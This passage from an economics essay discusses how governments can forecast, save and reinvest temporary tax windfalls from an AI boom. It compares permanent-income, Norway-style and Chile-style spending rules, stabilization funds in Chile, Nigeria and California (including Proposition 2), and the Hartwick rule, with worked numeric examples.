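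Chile's official forecasts had no such bias, which Frankel plausibly attributes to the independence of its panels, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. His data for Chile start in 1977 and the panels date from around 2000, so the panels can't explain the whole record. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa also avoided the bias, and 26 of the 33 countries in his sample were European. Forecasts can also be wrong because governments overspend after the budget passes, which an independent revenue forecast would not prevent.

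Later studies of Chile are less favourable. *A New Fiscal Framework for Resource-Rich Countries* (Eyraud, Gbohoui and Medas, 2023), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, reports that revenue forecasts using Chile's long-run copper price have systematically been too high, and that Chile's experts have persistently overestimated trend output. The copper panel set its price too low in unexpected booms and too high in busts. In Colombia, a similar committee treated some of the temporary revenue from an oil boom as lasting, and the government's underlying deficit always exceeded the limit.

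Outside experts have less reason than ministers to make the budget look better than it is, but they find booms just as hard to predict. Independent panels still seem worth having, because they remove one source of error and leaving forecasts to ministers has been worse. Frankel suggests protecting panel members from dismissal, as many countries do for central bankers, and perhaps moving more of the calculations out of the finance ministry, which in Chile still estimated mining tax revenue and trend GDP from the panels' figures.

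Forecasts can also be too low. In *Forecasting Corporation Tax Revenue in Ireland*, O'Connor (2026) notes that underestimates may make governments plan their spending more cautiously, which could delay useful services. But overestimates are harder to correct, because a government can spend unexpected revenue the following year but struggles to dismiss nurses or withdraw a benefit. Eyraud and colleagues cite evidence that exporters' spending rises with commodity prices but does not fall as far when prices drop. This supports the cautious forecasts that California's Legislative Analyst's Office recommends, provided that ministers do not spend the unexpected revenue every autumn.

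### Three spending rules

The standard economic advice for an exhaustible resource is the *permanent-income rule*. A government works out what all its expected resource revenue is worth today, adds what it has already saved, and spends only the return on the total:

yearly spending = ordinary revenue + r × (savings + present value of expected windfall revenue)

Here r is the real return, or the return after inflation. The *present value* of a future payment is the amount the government would need to invest now to have that payment when it is due. At a real return of 3 percent, a payment of 30 in two years has a present value of 30 ÷ 1.03² = 28.3. As the oil comes out of the ground, savings rise by as much as the remaining oil wealth falls, so spending can stay level forever.

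This version keeps total wealth constant after inflation. To keep its wealth growing in line with the economy, the government replaces r with r − g, where g is the economy's real growth rate. With a return of 3 percent and growth of 2 percent, it initially spends a third as much, and its spending then grows with the economy.

Norway's rule leaves expected revenue out of the calculation. The state's oil revenue goes into a sovereign wealth fund, and over the business cycle the budget may take out only the return that the fund can expect to earn:

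yearly spending = ordinary revenue + r × savings

Economists call this a *bird-in-hand rule* because it counts only money already in the fund. Norway set r at 4 percent in 2001 and lowered it to 3 percent in 2017 because the government expected lower returns. The change cut the permitted withdrawal by a quarter. If a government withdraws 4 percent a year from a fund that earns 3 percent, the fund shrinks by about 1 percent a year and is about a quarter smaller after 30 years.

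Chile's *structural balance rule* lets the government spend as if copper were at its long-run price:

yearly spending = revenue with output on trend and copper at its long-run price − target surplus

The target surplus was 1 percent of GDP at first, partly to pay for pensions and foreign debt. The government lowered it to 0.5 percent in 2007 and to zero in 2009, once it had largely paid off the debt. With a target of zero, the rule smooths spending over the copper cycle but does not build up savings for when the copper runs out.

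Chile's rule was unpopular during the boom. In June 2008 President Michelle Bachelet had a low approval rating, partly because her government insisted on saving most of the copper revenue. By mid-2009, when the copper price had fallen and the government was spending its savings to soften the recession, she had the highest rating of any president since Chile's return to democracy. Her government had saved more than the rule required, so the rule alone does not explain the rise in her approval.

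### The rules over five years

Suppose a government collects 100 a year in ordinary revenue. It also collects AI revenue of 20, 30, 20 and 5 in the first four years and nothing afterwards. The money arrives at the end of each year, and savings earn a real return of 3 percent. The present value of the AI revenue is:

20 ÷ 1.03 + 30 ÷ 1.03² + 20 ÷ 1.03³ + 5 ÷ 1.03⁴ = 70.4

The permanent-income rule allows the government to add 2.1 to its budget every year, which is 3 percent of 70.4. The table shows how much the government can spend under each approach on top of its ordinary revenue of 100.

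| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 20 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Spend everything | 20 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Spend permanent income | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Spend the return on savings | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.25 |

If the government spends everything, its budget reaches 130 in year two and falls back to 100 in year five, a cut of 23 percent. Under the permanent-income rule, it saves most of the money and has a fund of 70.4 by the end of year four. If it spends only the return on its savings, it waits longer to spend but ends up with a fund of 75 and slightly more to spend every year.

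Suppose the boom ends after the first year, so the government collects 20 and then nothing. A government that spent everything has to cut its budget from 120 to 100, and will be 30 short if it has already promised 130. A government using the permanent-income rule spent 2.1 because it expected three more years of revenue. It has 17.9 left, which earns about 0.5 a year, so it must either cut its additional spending by three-quarters or keep spending 2.1 a year and run out of money in about ten years. A government spending only the return on savings has the full 20 in its fund and can spend 0.6 a year indefinitely without making cuts.

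The permanent-income rule did fairly well here because the government expected a short boom. If it had expected AI revenue of 20 a year for ever, the present value would have been 20 ÷ 0.03 = 667, and 3 percent of 667 is 20, so under the rule it would have spent all of its AI revenue each year. Spending under the rule is therefore only as cautious as the revenue forecast, and governments make their least cautious forecasts during booms.

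To apply Chile's rule, a panel would have to decide how much AI revenue is normal. Suppose it chooses 10 a year and the target surplus is zero. The government then spends 110 every year, saving in the first three years and drawing on those savings from the fourth. If the panel never revises its estimate, the savings last through year eight. If the boom ends after one year, they last only through year two. In practice the panel would lower its estimate once the revenue had disappeared, so the rule would give the government some time to adjust. The rule works best for revenue that swings around a fairly stable level, and nobody knows yet whether AI revenue does.

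Norway's rule therefore seems the safest starting point for an AI windfall. Governments would need to estimate what the fund will earn, but they wouldn't need to forecast AI profits. The drawback is that people would have to wait for much of the benefit if the boom turns out to be permanent. In the example, a government receiving a permanent 20 a year would be spending only 3 by year six. Chile's approach may suit older revenue sources such as California's capital gains tax, because officials can compare past booms and crashes.

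The permanent-income rule suits oil revenue better than AI revenue, because an oil exporter has reserves to measure. *Sharing Resource Wealth Inclusively Within and Across Generations* (Pouokam, 2021) gives the usual rough estimate of how long reserves will last: remaining reserves divided by yearly production. The median for oil was 29 years in 2019, not counting future discoveries.

### Large funds, poor countries and public debt

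Norway's rule can become too loose once the fund is very large. Suppose the fund is worth four times the country's yearly non-oil GDP, which is realistic given that Kuwait's fund was worth more than five times the country's GDP in 2021. Spending 3 percent of the fund would then equal 12 percent of non-oil GDP. If a stock market boom raises the fund's value by 20 percent, the government may spend another 2.4 percent of non-oil GDP a year, perhaps when the economy is already overheating. The rule can therefore expose the budget to swings in share prices, even though it keeps out swings in the oil price. A government can reduce this problem by averaging the fund's value over several years, or by treating the 3 percent as a ceiling and spending less in booms.

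In poor countries, both the permanent-income rule and Norway's rule can be too strict, because they require people who lack schools and clinics to save for descendants who will probably be richer. Eyraud and colleagues also point out a technical problem with the version that keeps wealth constant relative to GDP. In many developing countries, the economy's growth rate (g) is higher than the return on savings (r), so the formula requires the government to spend less than its ordinary revenue.

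A modified permanent-income rule allows more public investment at first and less spending later. Whether the government recovers the money through taxes depends on how much the investment raises national income. Suppose the government in the example puts 20 into roads instead of its fund, where the money would have earned 0.6 a year. If taxes take a fifth of national income, the roads must earn a return of 15 percent, raising national income by 3 a year, to bring in the same 0.6. A much lower return would still leave citizens better off, because they keep the other four-fifths of the added income. So a road can be worth building and still leave a gap in the budget, which the government has to plan for.

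Governments can also abuse the exception for investment. Public investment pushed Timor-Leste's spending far above the government's own estimate of what was sustainable. In Ecuador, capital spending more than doubled between 2003 and 2014 while the government repeatedly changed its rules.

If a government has debt, it should compare the interest it pays with the return it expects on savings. Suppose the government in the example owes 75 at a real interest rate of 5 percent. Using its 75 of savings to repay the debt would save 3.75 a year in interest, while keeping the money in the fund would earn 2.25. The interest saved is also certain, whereas the fund may earn less than expected.

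Ghana paid an interest rate on its borrowing about five percentage points higher than the return on its oil funds. On savings of about $500 million, that gap cost roughly $25 million a year. Eyraud and colleagues report that Gabon also saved at low returns while paying more on its foreign debt, and that Ecuador at one time made its required deposits while falling behind on its bills.

Governments still have reason to save some money before they have repaid their debt. Borrowing becomes more expensive for exporters in a slump, so cash in hand can be worth more than the interest saved by repaying debt. During its copper boom, Chile both reduced central government debt to about 4 percent of GDP and saved about 12 percent of GDP in its sovereign wealth fund. An indebted government could sensibly build a modest reserve first, then repay its expensive debt, and only then save for the long term.

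Ireland plans to borrow for part of its saving, because its planned surpluses are too small to cover all the future contributions to its two savings funds. These are the Future Ireland Fund, mainly for the costs of an ageing population, and the Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund. By late 2025 the government had moved about €16 billion of windfall tax into them, according to gov.ie's *Tax growth remains steady to end October*. Projections in the council's *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026) show gross public debt rising from €208 billion in 2026 to €240 billion in 2030, although the government expects a surplus every year.

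Borrowing to save can make money if the funds earn more than the state pays in interest. Otherwise, it leaves the state no better prepared for a fall in corporation tax. The council wants the government to keep contributing to the funds but to run larger surpluses so that it does not need to borrow for them. That seems right for a country with record employment and corporation tax. Stopping the contributions would reduce borrowing only if ministers did not spend the money instead.

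### Signs that a rule is failing

Governments with fiscal rules do not reliably control their spending better than those without them. Eyraud and colleagues report that average debt in resource-rich countries was 47 percent of GDP before they adopted rules and 33 percent afterwards, but governments that adopt rules may already be more careful. Several studies, including one of 48 commodity exporters between 1970 and 2014, have found that rules do little to stop procyclical spending. About a quarter of resource-rich countries suspended their rules after commodity prices crashed in 2014. Stricter rules with independent monitoring seem to work better.

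A government can meet a simple deficit limit throughout a boom while its budget becomes more dependent on temporary revenue. Nigeria kept its deficit well below its limit of 3 percent of GDP in the years before the oil price collapsed, but it let spending rise and saved little. It exceeded the limit in 2015 and 2016. The budget balance excluding oil revenue would have shown the growing dependence years earlier. Rules that target this balance, or one calculated with a long-run oil price, also held up better in the crash because they do not require a government to cut spending every time the price falls.

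Ireland now faces the same risk. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council expects the headline budget to stay in surplus through 2030, but without windfall corporation tax it expects a deficit that grows from €11.0 billion in 2026 to €21.1 billion in 2030. After the October budget, the council said the government planned to spend about €6 of every €7 it collects in corporation tax (The Irish Times, *Budget puts public finances on worse trajectory, watchdog warns*, 2026). In the government's worst case, corporation tax falls to its 2020 level of €11.8 billion and the overall deficit reaches nearly €30 billion by 2030 (Bloomberg Tax, *Ireland Warns of Large Deficit if Corporate Tax Receipts Shrink*, 2025).

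Overspending can also become routine. Since 2014, excluding 2020 to 2022, Irish day-to-day spending has exceeded the budget by an average of 2.6 percent, or about €2.4 billion a year in today's money. Under European Union rules, Ireland's net spending, which counts tax cuts as spending, was supposed to grow by no more than 5.1 percent in 2025. The council estimates that it grew by 9.3 percent, and the European Commission estimates 6.7 percent. Ireland faces no penalty as long as its debt stays below 60 percent of GDP and its deficit below 3 percent, and the windfall makes both limits easier to meet.

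A government that repeatedly suspends or raises its limit on deficits or debt has in effect abandoned it. Mexico used its escape clause, which permits larger deficits in exceptional circumstances, for several years in a row. Mongolia capped public debt at 40 percent of GDP, then raised the cap several times as debt climbed to about 90 percent. One suspension in a severe recession may be sensible, but repeated changes suggest the limit was unrealistic or that ministers never intended to keep it.

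The council wants Ireland to pass a law limiting growth in net spending to the economy's sustainable growth rate, which it puts at 4.5 to 5 percent a year including inflation. Such a rule suits AI revenue because the ministry does not have to estimate the windfall. But the rule only limits growth from the current level of spending, and Ireland already spends €11 billion a year more than its lasting revenue. If spending and lasting revenue both grew by 5 percent a year, the government would obey the rule, but the gap would also grow by 5 percent a year. To close the gap, Ireland would have to keep spending growth below the limit for some years or raise other taxes.

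## Building a reserve for the years when revenue falls

A government that spends less than it collects in a boom needs somewhere to put the difference, usually a stabilization fund. The legislature has to decide when money goes in, how much to hold, when ministers may take it out and how to refill the fund afterwards.

### Deposits and withdrawals

Governments use several kinds of trigger for deposits into a reserve. Nigeria saved oil revenue when oil sold for more than the budget had assumed. Chile deposits part of its budget surplus. California sets aside a fixed share of revenue every year and adds more when taxes on capital gains are unusually high. A price trigger is little use for AI revenue because there is no single price to track. With a surplus trigger, the government deposits money it has saved, but if ministers spend all the extra revenue, there is no surplus to deposit.

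If revenue alone triggers deposits, a government must pay into the fund even when it is running a deficit. Suppose it collects 120, spends 125 and must deposit 10. It has to borrow 15, so its debt grows by 15 while the fund grows by only 10. The government is 5 poorer, although its reserve looks healthier. Ghana borrowed while saving in this way, on a much larger scale, before 2014. A deposit rule therefore needs a limit on spending or borrowing alongside it.

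Withdrawal rules need to be strict enough to stop ministers from spending the reserve whenever they like, but not so strict that the government has to cut services while the money sits unused. A sensible rule allows withdrawals only after something ministers cannot easily arrange, such as a fall in revenue below a set level. It also helps to limit how much they can take in the first year, since many slumps last longer than that.

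Refilling the reserve gets less attention than it should. After a slump, a government usually has new debts to repay and neglected services to restore, which leaves less money for the reserve. A rule that restarts deposits when revenue recovers is easier to keep than one that restarts them on a fixed date, which may arrive while the budget is still short.

### How large a reserve should be

Comparing a reserve with the worst fall in revenue in a single year makes the reserve look bigger than it is, because revenue can stay low for several years. Suppose a government collects and spends 100 a year. If its revenue drops to 80 and then recovers by 5 a year, the government is short by 20, 15, 10 and 5, or 50 in total. If the cost of its services also grows by 3 percent a year, the total shortfall over those four years is 68.

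California's experience is similar. A bad recession or market crash can cost the state half a year's revenue or more over a few years, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 2* (2026), an analysis written for voters. The state plans to spend about $250 billion this year, so half would be around $125 billion. It has about $20 billion in reserves that it can use for any programme.

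The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Rethinking California's Reserve Policy* (2025) uses a more careful method, borrowed from insurance and pensions. The office used the growth rates and swings in past revenue to simulate thousands of possible 50-year futures, from some with mild, infrequent recessions to one of the worst, with three crises the size of the Great Recession. It then chose an unfavourable future, at the 90th percentile, and calculated how much of the state's shortfalls each set of reserve rules would cover. It counted only the cost of established services, which it approximated as the average of three years of budgeted revenue, held at its level just before each fall in revenue.

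| Reserve rules | Share of shortfalls covered over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of 10% of General Fund taxes (the rules in 2025) | 30% |
| Ceiling of 20% | 50% |
| Ceiling rising to 50% by 2055 | 65% |
| Ceiling rising to 50% by 2055, with larger deposits in booms | 75% |

Raising the ceiling by 10 points covers another 20 percent of the shortfalls, but raising it by a further 30 points covers only another 15 percent. The office recommends the full 40-point increase. It advises against trying to cover much more, because the state would build up impractically large reserves if things went well. Under this plan, the state would still make some spending cuts or raise taxes in a severe slump.

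These estimates leave out schools and community colleges, which have their own reserve. They also assume that future swings will resemble past ones. If AI produces bigger booms and crashes than California has had before, a reserve filled to the same ceiling will cover less of the shortfall.

A government with a new source of revenue has no past crashes to simulate. It could instead work out how large a reserve it would need if the whole windfall disappeared. Suppose it spends 20 a year from the windfall and would need three years to wind that spending down in equal steps. It would be short by 20, then 13.3, then 6.7, so it needs a reserve of 40, or twice its annual spending from the windfall. A government that has used the money for one-off projects needs much less, because it can stop taking on new ones.

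### Chile's reserve and Nigeria's

Chile went into the 2008 financial crisis with a large reserve. Under a law passed in 2006, the government paid part of any budget surplus into a pension reserve and could put most of the rest into its Economic and Social Stabilization Fund. It deposited about $13 billion there in 2007, including some $2.6 billion from an older copper fund, and another $5 billion in 2008. By the end of 2008 the fund held about $20 billion. By then copper had fallen from nearly $4 a pound in July to less than $1.50.

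In January 2009 the government announced a $4 billion stimulus, worth nearly 3 percent of GDP, with public works, temporary tax cuts and cash payments to poor families. It withdrew about $9 billion from the fund that year and used more than half of it for other purposes, mainly to replace lost copper and tax revenue so that ordinary spending could continue. The fund still held about $11 billion at the end of the year.

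Chile's output fell by 1 to 2 percent in 2009 and grew strongly in 2010. It is hard to tell how much the fund softened the recession, because the central bank also cut interest rates sharply and copper prices recovered during 2009. But the government could increase spending during a global credit crisis without depending on foreign lenders, which few commodity exporters had managed before.

Chilean law put few conditions on withdrawals from the country's stabilization fund, but the structural balance rule protected the money during the boom. Chile has been less successful at refilling the fund, because later governments often ran deficits and had little to deposit. The fund never got back to its 2008 size, and after large withdrawals during the pandemic, it held only about $2.5 billion at the end of 2021.

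Nigeria's Excess Crude Account reached a similar size but failed. The government began paying into it in 2004, and the balance passed $20 billion in late 2008 but was below $4 billion by mid-2010. The first withdrawals were reasonable, since the oil price had crashed. But by 2010 oil was back above $70 a barrel, and the account should have been filling again.

Nigeria's account was weak because the constitution requires the federal government to share oil revenue with state and local governments, and the account had no secure exemption. State governors argued that the savings belonged to them and went to court. Federal and state officials could calm the dispute by sharing out some of the money, and they did so in good years as well as bad. Legislators could also shrink future deposits by assuming a higher oil price in the budget. For 2013, they raised the assumed price from the president's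 proposed $75 a barrel to $79.

Oil sold for more than $100 a barrel for most of the period from 2011 to mid-2014, yet the account held only a few billion dollars when the price crashed. By 2023 it held less than $500,000. A country that shares AI revenue with its regions could easily repeat this. It would be safer to agree on each region's share before making any deposits, or to give each region its own account within the fund.

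### Do funds make spending steadier?

Economists disagree about how well such funds work. *Natural Resource Funds and Their Stabilization Function* (Dymitrowska, 2026) reviews 21 studies of whether resource funds stabilize an economy. Some conclude that they do, some that they do only with good institutions or policies, and some that they are largely ineffective. Others reach no clear conclusion.

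The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The largest, by Sugawara, covers 68 countries and 32 funds and measures how much discretionary government spending varies. Taguchi and Ganbayar cover 41 countries and 54 funds and measure how far total spending strays from its average, as a share of GDP. Both studies find that funds are associated with steadier spending, and both allow a fund five years to start working. Shabsigh and Ilahi instead study the money supply, consumer prices and the exchange rate, which a fund can affect only indirectly.

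Bagattini also finds that funds succeed, based on a yearly score from zero to six for each government. Three of the points are for a budget in balance or surplus, an improving budget and falling debt. The other three depend on finances outside the resource sector. The first three are easy to earn when oil is expensive, with or without a fund, so a high score during a boom is weak evidence that the fund will help in a slump.

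Cautious governments are more likely to create funds, just as they are more likely to adopt fiscal rules, so comparisons between countries may overstate how much a fund restrains spending. Comparing a country with its own past only partly solves this, because the government may have created the fund just as it became more cautious. Comparisons could also understate a fund's effect if governments with the most volatile revenue are the most likely to want one. The studies make it plausible that funds help governments that already control their spending, but they are weak evidence that a fund will restrain a government that doesn't.

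### California's reserve before 2026

California's dependence on capital gains makes its revenue unusually volatile. The Pew Charitable Trusts, cited by the Legislative Analyst's Office, ranked it fifth most volatile among the 50 states. As a share of spending, California's reserves ranked 29th in 2024.

California voters did not create the state's main reserve, the Budget Stabilization Account, until 2004. The rules at the time called for deposits of 3 percent of revenue a year until the balance reached $8 billion or 5 percent of revenue, whichever was higher, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2014). The state had put in only about $2 billion when the Great Recession began, and it withdrew all of it within months.

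In 2014, 69 percent of California voters approved stricter rules for the state's reserve, according to Ballotpedia's *California Rainy Day Budget Stabilization Fund Act (2014)*. Each year the state sets aside 1.5 percent of the revenue in its General Fund, which pays for most state services. If taxes on capital gains bring in more than 8 percent of General Fund taxes, the state also sets aside the excess, minus the part it owes to schools. Half of the total goes into the reserve, and half pays down state debts, mainly for pensions and retired employees' health care. Subtracting the schools' part first avoids the kind of dispute that ruined Nigeria's account.

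The state recalculates each year's capital gains deposit in the following two years, as estimates of the tax revenue improve. It then adds any shortfall or takes back any excess. This makes the deposit less dependent on one forecast, though the correction may come after legislators have committed the rest of the money.

Legislators can withdraw money only by majority vote and only after the governor declares a budget emergency. In the first year of withdrawals, they can take no more than half of the balance. A budget emergency is either a disaster or a year in which the state cannot afford the largest of its last three budgets, adjusted for inflation and population. The flaw in this test is that if legislators increase spending in a boom, they also raise the level that the state must be able to afford, which makes it easier to declare an emergency later.

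Under the 2014 rules, required deposits stopped when the reserve reached 10 percent of General Fund taxes, and the state had to spend any further money on infrastructure. The state could still make voluntary deposits, which do not count towards the ceiling, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of ACA 20* (2026). GrowSF's *Proposition 2* (2026), a guide from a San Francisco advocacy group, was therefore wrong to tell voters that the state could not legally save more. However, a separate limit on state spending discouraged voluntary deposits because it treated money put into the reserve as money spent.

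The rules worked better than those of 2004 but saved little of the revenue from the next boom. California had surpluses of more than $100 billion across 2021-22 and 2022-23, but the formula required it to save only about $10 billion. Part of the surplus was a forecasting error. An opinion article in CalMatters (2026) says the state overestimated its revenue by $165 billion in 2022 and made spending commitments based on that estimate. Legislators then had to close budget gaps totalling $82 billion by early 2025, with a reserve that had peaked at $23 billion.

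The reserve was small mainly because the formula set aside too little while the money was coming in. The 10 percent ceiling had less effect, since it stopped required deposits in only two years and kept out only about $2 billion. The ceiling matters most in the office's simulations, but those cover 50 years, long enough for even modest deposits to fill a small reserve. In a boom that lasts two or three years, the size of each deposit can matter more.

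### What Proposition 2 changed

In November 2026 California voters approved Proposition 2, which changes both the ceiling and the formula. It had 60 percent support in the election-night count (Echelman, 2026, *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions*). The new rules start in the 2027-28 budget year (California Secretary of State, 2026, *Text of Proposed Laws*).

The reserve's ceiling rises from 10 to 20 percent of General Fund taxes. When taxes on capital gains exceed 10 percent of General Fund taxes, the state must set aside $1.5 billion for every $1 billion above that level, minus the schools' share. That share has usually been about 30 percent, and half of what remains goes to debt. At that share, the reserve gets about $525 million for each extra $1 billion, compared with $350 million under the old formula.

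The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group that studies how the budget affects people on low incomes, tested the new formula on the years from 2010-11 to 2023-24. The state would have set aside more money in six of the 14 years, and the extra would have been less than 2 percent of revenue each time. These amounts are modest compared with the surpluses of 2021 and 2022.

Proposition 2 also requires the state to keep using half of the set-aside money to pay down debt until 2040, ten years longer than before. The office's estimate that a 20 percent ceiling would cover half of future shortfalls was for an earlier proposal by the governor, which lacked the larger boom-year deposits. The estimate also assumed that all of the money would go into the reserve after 2030. The final measure could therefore cover more or less than half of the shortfalls, and the office told voters only that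 reserves would be higher.

### A boom and a crash under both ceilings

Suppose California collects $250 billion in General Fund taxes in each of three boom years, including $35 billion from capital gains. It starts with $20 billion in its reserve, and schools are owed 30 percent of the excess capital gains tax. The old threshold is 8 percent of $250 billion, or $20 billion, and the new one is 10 percent, or $25 billion. The yearly deposits, in billions of dollars, are:

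old rules: ½ × [1.5% × 250 + 0.7 × (35 − 20)] = 7.1

new rules: ½ × [1.5% × 250 + 0.7 × (5 + 1.5 × 10)] = 8.9

Share prices then crash, leaving a budget gap of $30 billion a year for two years, close to what the Legislative Analyst's Office expects after a crash. Legislators suspend deposits and withdraw half of the reserve in the first year and the rest in the second.

| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
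|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget gap before withdrawals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Reserve at end of year, old rules | 25 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Gap still to close, old rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Reserve at end of year, new rules | 28.9 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 23.3 | 0 |
| Gap still to close, new rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The reserve reaches the old ceiling of $25 billion in the first year. Over the boom, $16.4 billion that would have gone into the reserve pays for infrastructure instead. The infrastructure is useful, but the state cannot draw on it to pay nurses in a slump. The reserve stays below the new ceiling of $50 billion during the three boom years, but would reach it in a fourth, when the balance would otherwise grow to $55.5 billion.

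Under the new rules, the reserve covers 78 percent of the two years' gaps instead of 42 percent. About three-quarters of the improvement comes from the higher ceiling and the rest from the larger deposits. If the reserve started empty, it would not reach either ceiling in three years, and Proposition 2 would add only about $5 billion. If the boom ended after one year, Proposition 2 would add less than $4 billion, even with $20 billion already saved.

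In the office's crash scenario, share prices fall during 2027, just as the new rules take effect. California could therefore begin its stricter saving in a year when it has little excess revenue to save.

The example also assumes that legislators add no permanent programmes during the boom. If they added programmes costing $10 billion a year, the gap would be $40 billion instead of $30 billion. Even after emptying the larger reserve, the state would have to find $16.7 billion a year, almost as much as the $17.5 billion under the old rules. A fairly small increase in permanent spending can cancel nearly all the benefit of doubling the ceiling.

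### The arguments over Proposition 2

Supporters argued in the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 2* that the state had gone from a $100 billion surplus to a $50 billion deficit within a few years and needed a larger reserve. They also said the measure would stop legislators from committing a temporary windfall to permanent programmes. Democrats, Republicans, the firefighters' union and business groups backed their case. The first argument is strong, but the second overstates the measure's effect, because most of a boom's revenue still reaches the ordinary budget. In the example, the new rules set aside $17.8 billion of the $250 billion collected each year, and half of that pays down debt.

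According to LAist's *California has more revenue than expected thanks to AI* (2026), opponents made nearly the reverse argument, that a bigger reserve would encourage legislators to spend more. Legislators who feel protected from the next crash might well take more risks with the rest of the budget. California's recent record gives some support to the worry about spending, but it doesn't show that reserves caused the increase. General Fund spending grew from $146 billion in 2019-20 to a proposed $248 billion in 2026-27, and the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) concluded that the state could not afford both its existing services and the programmes it had added without changing its taxes.

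The opponents' most damaging charge was that within 24 hours of putting Proposition 2 on the ballot, its backers voted to suspend more than $5 billion in required deposits. No official agency checked the claim, but the supporters did not dispute it in their printed reply. If the claim is right, legislators skipped a deposit during an AI boom, when saving should have been easiest. The new measure does nothing to prevent this, because it keeps the same definition of a budget emergency.

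Opponents also warned, with reason, that taxpayers could lose rebates. Since 1979, California has capped how much tax revenue it can spend. If revenue exceeds the cap for two years in a row, half of the excess goes to taxpayers and half to schools. Under Proposition 2, money put in the reserve counts as spending when the state withdraws it, not when the state deposits it. This lets the state save revenue that it might otherwise have had to return, then spend it in a slump, when it is likely to have room under the cap. Supporters called the old treatment an accounting gimmick that rewarded spending over saving, and it did make a reserve harder to build.

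The California Budget & Policy Center also objected that the state must keep making its extra debt payments even in a budget emergency, when it may be cutting health care. In 2025 the state faced a $15 billion budget problem and froze enrolment of some immigrants in its health insurance programme for people on low incomes, while the debt payments continued. Repaying debt in good years makes sense, but forcing extra repayments in a slump works against the purpose of a reserve. The state could have kept the requirement but let legislators suspend it under the same conditions that allow them to suspend deposits.

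A reserve also cannot fix a budget that is short in normal years. The AI boom is "masking—but not resolving" an underlying shortfall in California's budget, according to a summary in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *State Budget Condition*. If the state uses its reserve to cover that shortfall, the money will run out and the gap will remain. Legislators would then have to cut spending or raise taxes anyway, with nothing saved for a crash.

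The new formula is an imperfect fit for AI revenue, even for saving a windfall. It responds to capital gains, but much of California's AI revenue comes from tax on employees' stock pay, which the state counts as wages. Stock pay can rise sharply without triggering a larger deposit, and can even reduce the deposit, because the formula measures capital gains taxes as a share of all General Fund taxes, and a surge in other taxes makes that share smaller.

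In its 2025 report, the Legislative Analyst's Office proposed a rule that would catch both. The state would calculate its average revenue growth over 20 years, apply that rate to its revenue from three years earlier, and save anything above the result. Suppose revenue was $200 billion three years ago and normally grows by 5 percent a year. The state would expect about $231.5 billion now. If it collected $260 billion, it would deposit $28.5 billion, whichever tax the money came from.

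This rule would also adjust if the boom turned out to be permanent. After three years, the higher revenue would become the new starting point, and deposits would stop unless revenue kept growing faster than normal. The state could then spend the additional money on lasting services. But a four-year boom would also look permanent under this rule, so legislators could start relying on the revenue just before it disappeared.

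## Reinvesting temporary revenue so that wealth does not shrink

A country needs assets that keep producing income after the boom, because a reserve cannot replace revenue that never returns. In the 1970s, economists worked out how much a country with exhaustible resources must invest to avoid growing poorer.

### The Hartwick rule

In 1974 the economist Robert Solow showed that a country could keep its consumption steady for ever while using up an exhaustible resource, as long as machines could gradually take the resource's place in production. Hartwick (1977), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, identified the investment policy that achieves this. Under the *Hartwick rule*, a country invests all the rent from its exhaustible resources in produced capital, which means machines, buildings, roads and other things that people make:

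investment in produced capital = rent per unit of the resource × units extracted

The proof also relies on a result about prices, the *Hotelling rule*. The owner of a barrel of oil can sell it now and earn interest on the money, or leave it underground and sell it later. Owners will sell some oil now and keep some for later only if the rent on a barrel rises at the rate of interest.

Suppose a country uses 10 million barrels of its own oil this year, at a rent of $30 each, and invests the whole $300 million in new machines. If the interest rate is 5 percent, the machines add $15 million to next year's output. The rent per barrel also rises by 5 percent, to $31.50, so if the country uses another 10 million barrels, it must invest $315 million. The extra $15 million of output pays for the extra $15 million of investment, and consumption stays the same. If the country uses fewer barrels instead,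 it loses some output, but the amount it must invest falls by about as much.

The general proof has the same steps. Let K be capital, R the amount of the resource used and F the output they produce. F_K is the output from one more unit of capital, which equals the interest rate. F_R is the output from one more unit of the resource, which equals its rent if extraction costs nothing. Under the rule, investment is F_R × R, so from one moment to the next:

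change in output = F_K × F_R × R + F_R × ΔR

change in investment = ΔF_R × R + F_R × ΔR

The last terms are identical. The first terms are too, because the Hotelling rule makes ΔF_R equal to F_K × F_R. Output and investment therefore change by the same amount, so consumption, which is output minus investment, doesn't change.

*An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability* (Solow, 1992) argues that each generation may use up resources if it leaves behind other assets of equal value. For countries that export minerals, Solow said, "the cardinal sin is not mining; it is consuming the rents from mining."

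### Assumptions behind the rule

A steady level of consumption can last only if capital, such as machines, can replace the resource. In the usual version of the model, this means that a 1 percent increase in capital must raise output by more than a 1 percent increase in the resource does. Hamilton (2015) points out this condition, which comes from Solow, in *Measuring sustainability in the UN system of environmental economic accounting*.

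Solow accepted that some places, such as Yosemite, cannot be replaced, and he thought the arithmetic of trade-offs does not apply to them. In *The Hartwick Rule*, Asheim and Buchholz (2000) borrow Richard Norgaard's example of a society that lives off a forest. Its descendants may gain more if it lets the trees grow than if it accumulates saws. In a later version of the paper, Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen (2002) prove that the Hartwick rule can hold even where capital cannot replace nature, but the society then follows it by preserving the forest.

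The rule also depends on correct prices. Asheim and colleagues describe a hypothetical economy that invests all its rent every year but still consumes too much, because it overestimates its reserves and they suddenly run out. They conclude that the rule describes what a sustainable economy looks like but has little value as an instruction to governments. This is a fair objection to treating the rule as a guarantee, but it is weaker against using the rule as a warning, since a country that consumes most of its rent is taking a large risk whatever the exact prices are.

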